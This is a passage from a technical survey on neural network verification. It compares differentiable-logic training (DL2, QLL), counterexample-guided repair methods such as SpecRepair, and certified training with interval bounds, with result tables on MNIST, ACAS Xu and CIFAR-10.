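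| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 54.0 (19.0) | 85.6 (31.0) | 99.6 (97.4) |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 0.0 (0.0) | 38.6 (10.4) | 88.2 (46.0) |
| Not-Both, dice | 40.9 (12.4) | 44.4 (13.5) | 93.8 (82.9) |
| Exactly-One, dice | 27.6 (6.2) | 25.3 (3.2) | 42.4 (14.7) |

Much of the improvement comes from the smaller region. Halving the radius raised the baseline, which had no logical training, from 2.0% to 66.6% on strong classification robustness for MNIST. Compared with the baseline at half radius, DL2 added 29 to 44 points on strong classification robustness and on clothing and footwear. On the dice, it produced no gain distinguishable from the variation between runs.

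With the radius halved, Marabou still proved no cases of classification robustness on MNIST for any of the four fuzzy logics. DL2's networks averaged 38.6% on the same property with a standard deviation of 40.9 points, so some did well and others failed almost completely.

The half-radius figures don't give a gap, because the attacks ran only at the full radius.

### Returning counterexamples to training

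An engineer can add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again. Flinkow and Monahan place their work within this cycle, but the QLL study's results come from training once and then verifying once.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the cycle as a sequence of optimisation problems. After the verifier has returned counterexamples x₁, …, x_N, the retraining step solves

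$$\min_\theta\ J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\text{sat}}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N$$

Here J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, and f_sat is a function that is non-negative exactly when the output satisfies the property. The verifier then searches the whole region for a new counterexample. If there is none, the cycle stops with a proof. Boetius and colleagues also show that the final weights solve the original problem, which imposes the condition on every input in the region.

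The cycle may never stop. Each round constrains the model only at the inputs found so far, and changing the weights can move the worst violation somewhere else. For a linear model the cycle must end, because the worst violation is always at a corner of the region and there are finitely many corners, but in a neural network it can be anywhere inside the region. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the cycle always ends for a neural network when the region is bounded.

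Repair can run for ever if the verifier returns an arbitrary counterexample instead of the worst one. An example with a single weight, θ, proves this. The model is θ − x, and the task is to keep |θ| as small as possible while ensuring that θ − x ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1 immediately, and one repair solves the problem. Another verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 0.3, and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair sets θ to the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

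In practice, this was not a serious problem. Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks and an MNIST classifier with both kinds of verifier. Searching for the worst violation often took fewer repair rounds, but each search was so slow that stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall. On MNIST, running PGD first and using the verifier only when PGD found no violation was faster still. After PGD could find no more violations, the verifier often found several more, which an attack-only evaluation would have missed.

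#### Measured against DL2

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) compared SpecRepair, a repair cycle of this kind, directly with DL2. SpecRepair uses a global optimiser to find counterexamples, adds a penalty for each one to the ordinary training loss, and doubles the penalty's weight if the violation survives retraining. When the optimiser finds no more, the verifier ERAN checks the network. They also tested nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, and used ERAN to check the final networks from all the methods.

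| Task | Method | Cases proved | Median accuracy after repair | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 cases | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 10 minutes |
| | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 3 hours |
| MNIST, 100 cases | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 3 minutes |
| | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 seconds |
| | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 5.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 100 cases | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 1.2 hours |
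| | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 7.4 hours |

For ACAS Xu, accuracy means agreement with the original network on random inputs, because the training data are not public.

SpecRepair's penalty is max(0, −f_sat), which is as flat as DL2's loss wherever the property holds, but its search minimises f_sat, which still has a slope there. This suggests that a flat loss does more harm in the search than in the weight updates, although the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, who were testing their own tool, attribute DL2's failures on ACAS Xu partly to its built-in cross-entropy loss and its lack of a stopping rule. On CIFAR-10, DL2 succeeded in more cases but lost about 8 points of accuracy.

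The image results are also narrow. Each repair is for a single picture, and the proof covers only the region around it, with ε = 0.03. The 100 successes on MNIST are 100 separate repairs, so they can't be compared with one network's verified satisfaction of 100% on a test set. SpecRepair also succeeded on ten groups of ten pictures and on three out of four groups of 25. At three minutes per picture, repairing all 60,000 MNIST training images one after another would take about four months, even if no repair undid an earlier one, and the proofs still wouldn't cover new pictures. The MNIST network also had an advantage because it had already gone through a form of training on guaranteed bounds.

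The objection about new pictures doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, whose properties have fixed input regions. Counterexample-guided repair is therefore better suited to controllers with a few inputs than to image classifiers.

### Lowering a proved upper bound

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in a region. The calculations that verifiers use can give an upper bound. If $\bar\ell_\theta$ stands for that upper bound, then

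$$\ell_\theta(x_{\text{att}})\;\le\;\max_{x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)}\ell_\theta(x)\;\le\;\bar\ell_\theta$$

Training can minimize an upper bound on the worst loss in a region of inputs. If that bound reaches zero for a DL2 loss, the training step has proved that no input in the region violates the property. This method doesn't search for the worst input, so it would avoid the problem that DL2's flatness causes for search.

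Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the main methods for classification robustness date from 2018. Minimising the bound limits the worst-case loss but doesn't necessarily reduce it, although *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) states that it provably does. For example, the bound could fall from 5 to 3 while the true maximum rises from 1 to 2. If training brings the bound down to zero, however, no violation remains.

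Most methods compute the bound with interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods are based on it.

#### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. If the property is f(x) ≤ 1.5, training on this bound penalizes a violation of 0.5 that doesn't exist. Multiplying the output by 0.75 could remove the penalty by lowering the bound to 1.5, but it would also lower the output for positive x from 1 to 0.75. If the correct output was 1, the network would become less accurate even though the property already held.

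A better solution in this case is the network 1 − ReLU(−x), which gives the same output as the original for every x in the region and has an upper limit of exactly 1 under interval arithmetic. Training on bounds can therefore also produce weights that compute nearly the same function but are easier to verify. In a large network both things happen, and the loss of accuracy depends on how often the interval bound can be made tight.

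The MNIST network that Mao and colleagues trained on guaranteed bounds had a gap of only half a point at ε = 0.3. Training on such bounds reduces accuracy more on harder images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the best certified networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than networks trained on attacks.

Newer methods try to lower this price with a loss that lies between the two bounds. The simplest is a weighted average:

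$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell_\theta(x_{\text{att}}) + \kappa\,\bar\ell_\theta$$

Setting κ = 0 trains on attacks, and setting κ = 1 trains on the upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that the ability to move continuously between these ends is crucial for the best performance. When κ is below 1, the average may be smaller than the true maximum, so a low training loss is no longer a proof and a verifier has to check the finished network.

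#### From robustness to other properties

In principle, the same method works for a logical loss. An engineer bounds each comparison in the formula and combines the bounds with the logic's "and" and "or". This gives a valid upper bound on the loss for DL2 and QLL, because their connectives never decrease when an input increases. Existing interval methods already do most of this for classification robustness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes methods that bound the true class's lead over every other class, and these leads are QLL's comparisons with the sign reversed.

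Formulas with "or" are harder. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the values of the parts, with lower values truer. For an exact "and", bounding each part separately loses nothing, because the largest value over all inputs and all parts is the same in whichever order one looks for it. For an exact "or", it can lose a great deal:

$$\max_x \min_i a_i(x)\;\le\;\min_i \max_x a_i(x)$$

Suppose a dice classifier gives two opposite faces the scores x and −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The scores are never both positive, so Not-Both holds for this pair. But each score can reach 1 on its own, so the separate bounds allow both to be 1. The resulting upper bound on the smaller score is 1, although its true maximum is 0. Robustness is the easiest kind of property for this method because it needs only "and".

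Splitting the region in two makes the property in the example provable. The first score is at most 0 for x from −1 to 0, and the second score is at most 0 for x from 0 to 1, so the property can be proved on each half. Shi and colleagues divided their region in a similar way while training the quadrotor controller, whose stability property contains an implication and therefore an "or". But that region has only eight dimensions. Image classifiers have many more input dimensions, so the splitting would have to be far more selective.

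Certified training has also moved beyond classifiers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* applies it to variational autoencoders, which encode data as probability distributions. The bound must then cover a possibly infinite set of distributions. Certified training with differentiable logics is still a proposal. Flinkow and colleagues listed it as future work in both their comparison of logics and their framework paper, and the QLL study trained only on attacked inputs.
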